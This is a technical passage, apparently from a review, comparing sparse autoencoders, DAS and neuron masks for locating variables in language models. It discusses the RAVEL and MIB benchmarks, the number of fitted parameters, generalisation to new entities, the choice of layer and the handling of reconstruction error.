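- *Tuning runs* are repeated trainings with different settings, from which the evaluator keeps the best.

A few labels can produce many pairs. Twenty labelled cities give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and each pair can appear with many prompt templates. The 400 training cities in RAVEL's "Entity" setting for Llama2-7B give 159,600 such pairs. A reader therefore can't infer from "trained on 30,000 pairs" how many cities were labelled.

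RAVEL's labels also take unusually little work to obtain. Evaluators keep only facts that the model reliably gets right, so they could use the model's own answers as labels. The "keep" cases in MDAS need extra prompts about the other attributes, but no extra facts. Labels take much more work to obtain for a variable that never appears in the model's output.

### Two million numbers against sixteen thousand

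DAS with 512 directions in Llama2-7B fits 512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 numbers. A mask over the SAE of Huang and colleagues fits one number per latent, or 16,384. Here are the counts for several methods, leaving out bias terms:

| What the labels or pairs are used to fit | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 4,096 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 16,384 |
| Classifier over SAE latents, for 6 continents | 98,304 |
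| DAS with 32 directions | 131,072 |
| DAS with 512 directions | 2,097,152 |
| Classifier over SAE latents, for 158 countries | 2,588,672 |
| DAS with 2,048 directions | 8,388,608 |

The classifier that picks the SAE's latents for "country" has more weights than a 512-dimensional DAS subspace, though its L1 penalty drives most of them to zero. So using the SAE didn't always involve less fitting than DAS in the 2024 comparison.

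DAS has slightly less freedom than its count suggests, because a swap depends only on the subspace, and many sets of directions span the same one. A $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space has $k(n-k)$ degrees of freedom, or 1,835,008 for 512 directions. That is still 112 times the number of entries in the SAE mask, each of which ends up either on or off.

The SAE has about 134 million weights, which can't overfit the attribute labels because SAE training never uses those labels. But Huang and colleagues used their list of entities to choose the SAE's training text. For each entity type, they sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that each mention an entity from the training set.

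A method with many parameters can still do well on new data. On the small multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues gave DAS half the dimensions of the residual stream to find the answer token. In Llama-3.1 8B, that is about 8.4 million parameters trained on roughly 300 pairs, or 28,000 parameters per pair. DAS still averaged 94 across layers. One reason may be that the edited activation must pass through the rest of the language model, which makes it harder for DAS than for a classifier to attach arbitrary answers to arbitrary directions.

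### Tuning runs and computing time

Huang and colleagues tried four subspace sizes for DAS, the same four for the adversarial probe, and four penalty strengths for principal components. They describe only one dictionary size for the SAE, so they tuned the choice of latents but didn't try to learn better ones.

Some tuning doesn't appear in a study's own budget. Mueller and colleagues set the DAS subspace for RAVEL to an eighth of the residual stream based on the 2024 experiments, so DAS benefited from an earlier group's tuning runs.

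Huang and colleagues report these times on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| SAE training, one pass over 100,000 examples | 100 seconds |
| Neuron mask, 1,000 pairs | 35 seconds |
| DAS or MDAS with 128 directions, 1,000 pairs | 50 seconds |
| Adversarial probe with 128 directions, 100 iterations | 1 hour |
| Scoring any method, 1,000 pairs | 20 seconds |

SAE training takes the least compute per example because it doesn't backpropagate through the language model. But the 100 seconds don't include the time to collect the activations.

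At these rates, DAS needs 25 minutes for 30,000 pairs. Trying four subspace sizes at all 32 layers would take about 53 hours for one attribute, even if the larger subspaces took no longer to fit than one with 128 directions. If an evaluator gave two methods the same labelled data but let one search every layer and the other only one layer, the first would get far more computing time.

### New entities and new prompts

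RAVEL's "Entity" setting, with new entities, and its "Context" setting, with new templates, make different demands on a method. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from layer 7, and their accuracy on development data shows how much this matters:

| Attribute | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| City: country | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| City: language | 0.60 | 1.00 |
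| City: latitude | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: country of birth | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: award year | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Physical object: colour | 0.49 | 1.00 |

A classifier can get a perfect score on new templates by memorising entities. Each activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, and there are only a few hundred entities of each type. If the entities' vectors are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit any labels, including random ones.

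The new templates may also change the vectors very little. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Paris" depends only on the text up to that word. "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a city in the country of" therefore produce exactly the same vector there. A template that puts solved examples before the city does change the vector, but a classifier may still identify Paris and output "France" without having learned anything that French cities share. It needs those shared features to classify cities it has never seen, and its accuracy on them drops to 0.78.

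Memorising is harder in a swap, because the new activation has to make the language model produce the right answer. Even so, the subspace methods do much better on entities from their training data. These are the results for laureates' country of birth:

| Method | Cause, new entities | Cause, new templates | Isolation, new entities | Isolation, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 49.0 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
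| DAS | 25.3 | 72.8 | 80.9 | 37.1 |
| MDAS | 28.0 | 72.8 | 88.8 | 86.6 |

MDAS changes the country of birth for most laureates it trained on, while rarely disturbing their other attributes. For new laureates, it usually fails to change it. The SAE's latents do no better on familiar laureates, so the choice of setting affects the gap between the two methods. These are MDAS's leads over the SAE in Disentangle points:

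| Entity type | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Nobel laureate | 12.6 | 27.2 |
| Verb | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Physical object | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Occupation | 14.9 | 18.9 |

The lead is larger with new templates for every type except cities. Memorising probably explains part of this, but the "Context" setting also trains on all the entities instead of half, which could help a method learn something general. New templates can also be harder than new entities. When MDAS targets a city's language, its Cause score falls from 51.7 on new cities to 20.0 on new templates.

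Memorising is acceptable if a user only wants to edit a fixed list of laureates, but someone who claims to have found the model's representation of "country of birth" should show that it works for laureates outside the training set. Mueller and colleagues apply a similar test to indirect object identification, using a private test set with names that don't appear in the public training or test data.

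### From 110 training questions to 100,000 examples

The datasets in MIB differ greatly in size. Mueller and colleagues generated 260 of the simple multiple-choice questions, which ask about the colour of an object, and put the arithmetic set at about 75,000 items, although their listed splits add up to about 63,000. These are the training splits and the approximate number of examples they used to train masks and DAS:

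| Task | Training split | Examples used | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, colours | 110 | 300 | 8 |
| Multiple choice, easy science | 2,251 | 9,000 | 2 for Gemma-2, 1 for Llama-3.1 |
| Two-digit addition | 34,400 | 30,000 | 1 |
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 |

The number of examples can exceed the size of the split because one question can have several counterfactuals. Training on the same examples can still involve different numbers of updates. On RAVEL, training used a batch size of 32 for Gemma-2, which gave about 940 updates, and 128 for the larger Llama-3.1, which gave about 230.

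The two multiple-choice tasks come close to an experiment on the number of labels. They use the same format, the same two target variables (the position of the right answer and the answer token) and the same language models. The science task has about 20 times as many training questions. Averaging over both variables, both models and all layers gives these scores:

| Features | Colours, 110 questions | Easy science, 2,251 questions |
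|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| Neurons, with mask | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| SAE latents, with mask | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| Principal components, with mask | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| Full vector | 57.0 | 55.3 |

DAS leads SAE latents by about 20 points on the small task, which has 110 questions, and 18 on the large one. If SAEs had a strong advantage when labels are scarce, the lead should have been much smaller on the small task. Only principal components do much worse there, which fits what Mueller and colleagues suspect, that the small task has too few examples to compute them well.

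This comparison is still loose. The colour questions all look alike, so 110 of them may cover their task better than 2,251 science questions cover theirs. The public test set for colours has only 50 questions. Many users would also have fewer than 110 training questions.

### What happens with only a few pairs

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues report how the scores of DAS or a learned mask change with the number of training pairs, so their results can't show whether DAS keeps its lead on RAVEL with 20 or 50 pairs.

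There is a reason to expect masks over sparse latents to have trouble. The gradient for a mask entry $m_i$ passes through

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{new},i}}{\partial m_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma'\!\left(\frac{m_i}{T}\right)\bigl(f_{\text{source},i} - f_{\text{base},i}\bigr).$$

If latent $i$ is inactive on both inputs, the difference is zero and the pair provides no information about that latent. A latent that is active on a share $p$ of the entities therefore gets a training signal from at most $1-(1-p)^2$ of the pairs.

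Suppose one latent represents a single country and is active on 1 in every 158 cities. It would get a signal from about 379 of 30,000 pairs, which may be plenty, but from only about 4 of 300. A latent for a continent with a sixth of the cities would get a signal from about 92 of the 300. Training a mask on few pairs could therefore find the continent latents but leave most of the country latents close to their starting values.

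DAS directions don't have this problem, since two different activations nearly always differ along any given direction. But DAS has many more parameters to fit, so it may be more likely to overfit a small sample. The argument about gradients suggests where SAE masks would struggle, but it doesn't show which method would perform better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide the closest direct evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. On the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 in 20 steps. For each SAE classifier, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

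Kantamneni and colleagues' main test imitates a user who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The user starts with five kinds of classifier trained without an SAE, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Adding SAE classifiers to the options did not improve the final choice's average test performance at any sample size. With plenty of balanced data, the user chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse.

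This procedure could hide a small advantage for SAEs. With a handful of examples, validation scores are noisy, and an extra option gives the user another chance to choose badly. However, SAE classifiers also scored lower on average than plain logistic regression in a direct comparison, so noisy selection can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested classifiers on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance in language or in naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression there too. This counts against the idea that latents learned from varied text will carry over better to unfamiliar inputs.

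All of these experiments test detection, not swaps. Mueller and colleagues also point to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering a model's output, in which SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines. Steering is closer to a swap, but a comparison across sample sizes on RAVEL or MIB is still missing.

To get that comparison, an evaluator would have to vary the number of cities and the number of pairs separately, because 300 pairs built from 18 cities give a method much less variety than 300 pairs built from 600 cities.

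### Non-linear training in the 2025 shared task

More flexible fitting can also raise the supervised score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on MIB, run by a workshop on interpreting language models. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part about locating variables, submitting two extensions of DAS.

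The first, called the non-linear featurizer, adds a small neural network to the step that mixes features from the base and source inputs:

$$h = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h).$$

Here $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The second extension, called the orthogonal projection, keeps the tanh but drops the extra network. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the averages across layers were:

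| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, with mask | 64 | 50 | 55 | 56.3 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 65.3 |
| Non-linear featurizer | 83 | 70 | 72 | 75.0 |
| Orthogonal projection | 84 | 70 | 72 | 75.3 |

The supervised lead over SAE latents grows from 9 points to 19. Both extensions score higher than the mixture of factor analyzers from Shafran and colleagues, which had matched plain DAS on this model.

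Gains elsewhere were small. On the colour questions, the non-linear featurizer improved on DAS by 1 to 4 points in Llama-3.1. For the carry in two-digit addition, the orthogonal projection scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

Non-linear features may not have caused the improvement on RAVEL. Arad and colleagues write that the non-linear featurizer's extra network applies only during training. If the final swap uses ordinary linear directions, DAS had missed a much better linear subspace, and its published score understated what a linear subspace can achieve. The DAS figures in the comparison are also identical to those of Mueller and colleagues, who had not tuned DAS exhaustively. Running plain DAS with Arad and colleagues' training settings would show how much of the 10-point gain came from tuning.

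### When a featurizer is too powerful

A high score is not evidence about the language model if the featurizer is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted invertible map can align any neural network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs give different activations and that every possible answer has some activation that produces it.

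A map can then work like a lookup table. Suppose it maps the activation for "Paris is in the continent of" to the code (Europe, prompt 1) and the activation for a prompt about Tokyo to (Asia, prompt 2). Replacing Europe with Asia in the first code gives (Asia, prompt 1), which no real input has. The inverse map can send this code to any unused activation that makes the network output "Asia". For a prompt about the language of Paris, it can choose an unused activation that makes the network output "French". The swap succeeds on every prompt even if the network has no representation of continents.

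Sutter and colleagues also show this in experiments, where non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on indirect object identification in language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the task with the smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models, although those models can't perform it. The map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the language model trained. An evaluator could therefore look at how complex a map has to be to reach a given score, as well as the score itself.

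They note that the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear, so this proof doesn't apply to plain DAS. The results for laureates suggest that plain DAS can still memorise familiar entities to some extent. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive featurizers may find features that the model doesn't contain, and call for more checks on the shared-task results.

Testing on new entities is one such check. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training on 400 cities will find it. A lookup table learned from those cities has no entry for a new one. Another check would be to train the same featurizer on a randomly initialised model. If it scored nearly as well there, its score on the trained model would be little evidence of what that model had learned.

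The capacity limit should apply to any component trained on labels or counterfactual pairs. An SAE's encoder is non-linear, but it isn't trained to act as a lookup table for continents, because its training includes no supervision about which cities belong to which continent. Only the mask gets that supervision, and it can only switch existing latents on or off.

### Does reuse pay for the SAE?

A defender of SAEs could reply that comparing costs for one variable is unfair. DAS starts again for every variable, while an SAE needs training only once. If training the SAE takes time $T$, finding a variable with a mask takes $c_M$, and finding it with DAS takes $c_D$, the total times for $m$ variables are

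$$\text{SAE: } T + m\,c_M, \qquad \text{DAS: } m\,c_D .$$

The SAE is cheaper overall once $m > T/(c_D - c_M)$, provided that a mask is cheaper than DAS.

With 30,000 pairs and the times that Huang and colleagues report, a mask takes 1,050 seconds and DAS takes 1,500, so the mask saves seven and a half minutes per variable. At that rate, the time saved would equal the SAE's training time after 80 variables if training took ten hours, and after 800 if it took 100 hours. A user who downloads a public SAE saves time from the first variable. These estimates favour the SAE somewhat, because the 35 seconds per 1,000 pairs are for a mask over neurons, and fitting a mask over SAE latents also requires running the encoder and decoder.

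The saving is modest because both methods run every pair through the language model and compute gradients through it. Picking latents with a classifier avoids this and would save much more time, but that selection rule did badly in the original RAVEL comparison. Reuse also doesn't reduce the number of labels unless a mask needs fewer pairs than DAS, and the experiments that could show this are missing.

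Neurons are a bigger problem for the argument that the reusability of SAE latents justifies accepting a lower score than DAS. Neurons need no training and can also be reused for every variable. In the results of Mueller and colleagues, masks over neurons had higher layer averages than masks over SAE latents on every task where they tested both. By the reuse argument, then, neurons are the better choice on this benchmark.

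Many SAE latents come with written descriptions, which gives them one reusable advantage over neurons. A user could have a language model shortlist latents that seem to concern continents and then train a mask over only those, which might take far fewer pairs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with classifiers, asking OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to a task. On inputs unlike the training data, using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight improved the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight.

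## Where the intervention is made and what happens to reconstruction error

A swap can change a model's answer only if the chosen vector contains the variable and later layers still read it from there. The intervention site can therefore limit any method's score. An SAE's score also depends on how evaluators treat its reconstruction error.

### Layers that are too early or too late

When a model starts processing "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at each token holds little more than the token itself. The first layers add facts about Paris to the vector at the Paris token. Later, attention heads copy the relevant facts to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A swap at the Paris token should work best after the facts are added and before they are copied.

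Chaudhary and Geiger found that in GPT-2 small, DAS separated a city's country from its continent with about 95 per cent accuracy in the first seven of the 12 layers, then got worse. They attribute the decline to knowledge about the city moving away from its token. Karvonen and colleagues found the same limit when measuring feature absorption, because removing a latent has no effect once the model has moved the relevant information to the final position.

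Huang and colleagues intervene only on the residual stream at the entity's last token. They expect this token to accumulate information about the whole entity, and all the other components' contributions pass through the residual stream. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into two tokens, the second of which is "is". In the first layers, the vector at "is" can contain almost nothing about France, so a swap there would mostly replace information about a word fragment.

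When the attribute is a city's country, MDAS's performance depends on the layer. The features it finds in early layers don't carry over to new cities, so Cause is low. From layer 8 on, Cause is fairly high, but Isolation starts at only about 0.5 and rises to about 0.8 by layer 16, where Disentangle peaks. If Cause stayed level between those layers, the rise in Isolation would add about 15 points to Disentangle. MDAS's lead over the SAE on new cities was about 21 points, so the choice of layer can matter almost as much as the choice of method.

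It isn't clear how Huang and colleagues chose the layers behind their published scores. In the main text, they write that they evaluated every method at every layer and reported the highest test score, but in the appendix they write that they chose layer 16 for city attributes and layer 7 for the other four entity types. If they used each method's own best layer, they treated the methods equally, although choosing by test score inflates every method's score a little. If they compared all the methods at layer 16, where MDAS does best on country, a method that peaks at another layer would look worse than it is.

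Layer 7 is also a puzzling choice because, for a city's country, it comes just before MDAS features begin to work on new cities. If the pattern is similar for laureates and verbs, the choice of layer may partly explain MDAS's low Cause scores on unseen ones. This is a guess, since the published curve covers only a city's country.

### The prompt's last token and the attention heads

Mueller and colleagues try two tokens at each layer and keep the better one. On RAVEL, these are the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. On the multiple-choice tasks, they are the letter of the correct option and the last token of the prompt.

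In RAVEL, the last token of the prompt is a useful place to intervene only with some sources. Half of the source inputs are questions about a city, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention one. A Wikipedia sentence can end on any topic, so the vector at its last token may not contain the city's country. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the country in Gemma-2 2B using questions as sources, DAS reached high accuracy in layers 18 and 19. With Wikipedia sentences, its scores were generally lower, and the signal appeared at the city's token in the middle layers.

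At sites close to the output, a swap can also succeed by moving a different variable. Mueller and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 for the variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. With pairs that differed only in the carry, swaps at the last token in the middle layers seemed to move this variable. But in those pairs the carry always changes the tens digit of the answer, and the researchers think the swaps were moving that digit. With randomly chosen pairs, where the carry no longer predicts the output, the swaps failed completely.

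Attention heads offer a narrower site than the residual stream. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues worked with four heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, that lower the probability of the repeated name. The heads use both the identity of that name and its position in the sentence. For the full vector swap, they tried different subsets of heads for each variable, and settled on three heads for position and a single head for identity. The score is the squared error in predicting the gap between the model's preferences for the two names, so lower is better:

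| Features | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Neurons, with mask | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components, with mask | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Choosing the right heads partly separates the two variables, position and identity, without any featurizer. DAS then lowers the error by about 10 per cent for position and 26 per cent for identity. For position, it barely improves on a neuron mask, though its lead in the residual stream is usually much larger. The comparison doesn't include SAEs, so it can't show whether the gap between SAEs and DAS would also shrink at a narrower site.

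### Which methods can search over sites

An evaluator can apply DAS and neuron masks to any vector in the model, but an SAE works only at the layer and component it was trained on. An evaluator who relies on public SAEs is therefore limited to the sites that other people chose.

Apollo Research's dictionaries for GPT-2 small cover only layers 1, 5 and 9. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for their suite, but all are for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Mueller and colleagues could compare SAEs with other methods across layers in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 because they had the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. They report no SAE scores for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the smallest model in their multiple-choice tests.

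Restricting SAEs to a few layers puts them at a disadvantage, mainly because the best layer may not be among them. For country in Gemma-2, DAS averages 57 across layers but reaches 67 at its best layer, so a method confined to a typical layer could score 10 points lower because of the layer rather than its features.

The other disadvantage is statistical, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that all layers are equally good and that each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. On average, the best of three layers will score about 1.7 points above the true value, and the best of twelve about 3.3. DAS, with twelve layers to try, would therefore gain about 1.6 points over an SAE with three. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the layers are tested on the same prompts and their errors are correlated.

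Training new dictionaries removes the restriction but takes time. Huang and colleagues trained theirs at the site they intended to use, on sentences about one entity type. Covering all 32 layers for five entity types would take 160 dictionaries. At the speed they report, training all 160 for one pass each would take about four and a half hours in total, plus the time to collect activations. Large general-purpose dictionaries would take far longer.

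When training new dictionaries would take too much compute, evaluators can limit every method to the sites that already have one. The RAVEL test of Karvonen and colleagues does roughly this, swapping latents only at the entity's final token. Their supervised reference, which trains MDAS together with a mask, reaches a Disentangle score of 0.87 on cities and Nobel laureates. Without such a reference, evaluators could not tell whether an SAE scored low because of its latents or because no method would succeed at that layer.

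### Best layer or average over layers

Even with the same search for every method, the ranking can depend on how evaluators summarise the layers. Mueller and colleagues report both the average over layers and the best layer. Here are their scores for Gemma-2 on the easy science questions, where "answer" is the letter that the model is about to print and "position" is the place of the correct option in the list:

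| Features | Answer, average | Answer, best | Position, average | Position, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Neurons, with mask | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Principal components, with mask | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| SAE latents, with mask | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Full vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

On the answer, DAS comes first by average and fourth by best layer. The full vector goes from last to first.

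Mueller and colleagues point out that the full vector's perfect score follows logically from where the intervention is made. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token directly from the vector at the prompt's last token, so replacing that vector with the source's makes the model output the source's answer, which the test counts as correct. This would happen in any transformer, however it arrived at its answer.

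A mask over neurons or principal components can get nearly the same result by switching on almost every feature, but DAS had only half the dimensions of the residual stream for this variable. That limit probably explains why DAS's best score is a few points lower, and the gap has little to do with how well DAS separates variables.

Position is a better test. The benchmark averages over three kinds of pairs, in which the source has the correct option in a different position, uses different letters for the options, or both. A successful swap of position should make the model print the base question's letter for the option at the source's position. Here is what a full swap at the last token after the last layer would do:

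| What differs in the source | Expected letter | Letter after the full swap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Source's answer, since the letters match | Source's answer | Yes |
| Letters | Base's own answer | Source's answer | No |
| Both | Base's letter at the source's position | Source's answer | No |

With equal weights, the score would be about 33. The full vector's 74 must therefore come from some other site, probably one where the model has computed the position but hasn't yet retrieved the letter. That score is evidence of where the variable is, although it was obtained without a featurizer. The full vector's best score is 4 points higher than the SAE's, but its average is 11 points lower.

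Averaging scores over layers shrinks the gap between methods, because the average includes layers where the variable isn't at either of the tokens tested and every method scores poorly. If half of the layers are like this, a 20-point gap in the other half becomes a 10-point gap in the average.

The effect on RAVEL is milder because there is no site where a full swap is guaranteed to succeed. Across RAVEL's six results, swapping SAE latents beats swapping the full vector by a mean of 7.7 points when scores are averaged over layers and by 4.3 points at the best layer. For country in Gemma-2, though, swapping the full vector ties with swapping SAE latents through a trained mask on the layer average, at 49, and wins by one point at the best layer.

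An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by plotting the score at each layer beside the full vector's score at the same layer and token. An evaluator who needs a single number should choose the layer using validation data and leave out sites where swapping the full vector can't fail.

### Two ways to write a swap back

Suppose the evaluators have settled on a site and a mask has produced the new latent values $f_{\text{new}}$. They can decode these values and put the result into the model in place of the original activation:

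$$h_{\text{insert}} = W_d f_{\text{new}} + b_d .$$

Or they can leave the original activation where it is and add only the change in the decoded latents:

$$h_{\text{keep}} = h_{\text{base}} + W_d\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{base}}) .$$

To see how the two are related, write $\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = W_d f_{\text{base}} + b_d$ for the SAE's reconstruction and $e_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} - \hat{h}_{\text{base}}$ for its error. Substituting these into the second formula gives

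$$h_{\text{keep}} = W_d f_{\text{new}} + b_d + e_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{insert}} + e_{\text{base}} .$$

The second method therefore adds back everything in the base activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

An empty mask swaps nothing, so $f_{\text{new}} = f_{\text{base}}$. The first method then gives $\hat{h}_{\text{base}}$, which differs from the original activation unless the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. The second gives $h_{\text{base}}$ exactly, so the model's behavior is unchanged.

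When a full mask swaps every latent, neither method reproduces the source activation. The first method gives $\hat{h}_{\text{source}}$, which lacks the source's reconstruction error. The second gives $h_{\text{source}} - e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{base}}$, which replaces that error with the base's. If the two errors are equally large and unrelated, the second result is $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the source activation as the first.

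In the toy case with two neurons, the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5). Suppose an SAE reconstructs them as (2.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 4.6). The base's reconstruction error is then (0.4, −0.2).

| Mask | Exact result | Decoded vector inserted | Error kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (3, 1) | (2.6, 1.2) | (3, 1) |
| Full | (1, 5) | (0.8, 4.6) | (1.2, 4.4) |

DAS, neurons and principal components reproduce the exact result in both rows, because their coordinates lose nothing.

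### Four dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger measured how much damage reconstruction can do. They tried to change the country GPT-2 small associates with a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. They built 3,200 interventions from 40 single-token cities and used 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing.

They trained masks over four public SAEs. One came from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs to preserve the language model's output, and the second also to preserve the activations in later layers. These are the Disentangle scores at the two layers that the study reports in detail:

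| Features | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, output | 54 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performs about as well as neurons. Its lead of one or two points at layer 1 is too small to mean much with a test set of 640 interventions.

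Neurons are also a weak baseline here. At layer 1, the OpenAI mask for country changed the country in 95 per cent of cases and preserved the continent in 51 per cent. The mask for continent changed the continent in 49 per cent and preserved the country in 97 per cent. These results, like those of the neuron masks at this layer, are close to what one would get by swapping everything for country and nothing for continent.

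Chaudhary and Geiger then replaced activations with their plain reconstructions, without swapping any latents, and counted how often GPT-2 still gave the right answer. The percentages below are for the base prompts of the country and continent test sets, in that order:

| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 and 95 | 88 and 90 |
| Bloom | 56 and 47 | 77 and 86 |
| Apollo, output | 67 and 35 | 84 and 76 |
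| Apollo, output and later layers | 1 and 0 | 83 and 61 |

The study's main results and its appendix identify the Apollo SAEs at layer 5 differently. Both tables here follow the appendix, and this choice changes the Disentangle scores by at most one point.

A large reconstruction error doesn't always change many answers. At layer 5, the first Apollo SAE has a squared error of 2,383 on the country set and preserves 84 per cent of the answers. The Bloom SAE has a smaller error, 937, but preserves only 77 per cent. Apollo's training penalises errors by their effect on the output, so large errors can remain in directions that have little effect on it.

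The effect of reconstruction error also depends on the layer where the intervention is made. At layer 11, the Bloom SAE's squared error is about 850,000, yet the model keeps all of its answers. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later computation uses the vector at the city's token, and replacing it with any other vector would leave the answer unchanged. At layer 10, the error is lower, about 530,000, but the model keeps only 23 per cent of its answers on the country set and 3 per cent on the continent set. A high survival rate in a late layer may therefore be no evidence of the dictionary's quality.

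Lost knowledge doesn't fully explain the Disentangle scores either. At layer 5, the first Apollo SAE preserves about as much knowledge as the Bloom SAE but scores roughly 20 points lower. Its latents probably mix country and continent more, or the mask selected the right ones less accurately.

Chaudhary and Geiger don't specify which way they wrote the swaps back, and their results give evidence for both. If they kept the reconstruction error, swapping nothing would always be an option, and it should score in the low seventies on this data. The Bloom SAE scores only 43 and 45 at layer 1, which suggests that they inserted the decoded vector. But the second Apollo SAE preserves almost no knowledge at layer 1, and its mask still changes the country correctly in 86 per cent of cases. That would be very hard with decoded vectors from which GPT-2 can't recover the country. The swaps and the reconstruction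 test may have handled this SAE differently, or one of them may contain an error.

### What the benchmarks do with the error

The benchmarks differ on this point as well as on the site:

| Study | Site for RAVEL | What goes back into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Entity's last token; layer 16 for cities, layer 7 for the rest | Decoded vector |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | City's only token; detailed results for layers 1 and 5 | Not specified |
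| Karvonen and colleagues | Entity's last token; layer 12 for their own Gemma-2 2B SAEs | Decoded vector |
| Mueller and colleagues | Each layer, at the better of two tokens | Decoded vector plus the base's error |

Huang and colleagues define the SAE's inverse as the decoder alone, without adding back the reconstruction error. They warn that the method becomes less faithful to the language model as this error grows, a problem none of their other featurizers has. Mueller and colleagues add the error back because their framework requires a featurizer to be invertible.

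Karvonen and colleagues offer the only direct evidence on how adding the reconstruction error back affects results. They typically add it back in their zeroing tests, so that any change comes from the targeted latents and not from a large, destabilising error. When they tried this on RAVEL, it lowered Cause and often lowered Disentangle by about 0.02, so they left the error out.

One likely reason that discarding the error helps is that the error contains some of the information the swap is supposed to replace. Suppose the model answers with whichever country has more support in the vector. In the activation for Paris, France has 1.00 units of support: 0.45 in the latents that the mask selects, 0.25 in other latents and 0.30 in the error. In the activation for Tokyo, the selected latents hold 0.45 units for Japan. The French language has 0.70 units in latents that the mask leaves alone and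 0.30 in the error.

| Treatment of the error | Support for France | Support for Japan | Country given | Support for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.55 | 0.45 | France | 1.00 |
| Dropped | 0.25 | 0.45 | Japan | 0.70 |

Dropping the reconstruction error makes the change of country succeed but weakens support for the language, so Cause should go up and Isolation may go down. Disentangle is the average of these two scores, so a difference of 0.02 in Disentangle means their sum differs by 0.04. If keeping the error did not lower Isolation, it must have lowered Cause by at least 0.04.

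Part of the Cause score then comes from deleting information that no latent represents, which isn't evidence that the selected latents represent the country. DAS and neuron masks don't gain score this way, because they leave the unselected part of the base activation intact. Keeping the error therefore makes their comparison with SAEs fairer, even though it tends to lower SAE scores.

A difference of 2 points is well above the noise Chanin measured for Disentangle on repeated runs, where 0.4 points was enough to tell two runs apart. It is also most of the 3 points by which SAE latents trailed neurons in the layer averages on RAVEL, where Mueller and colleagues kept the reconstruction error. If the effect is the same for their dictionaries and masks, dropping the error might have brought SAE latents nearly level with neurons, but would still have left SAE latents about 7 points behind DAS.

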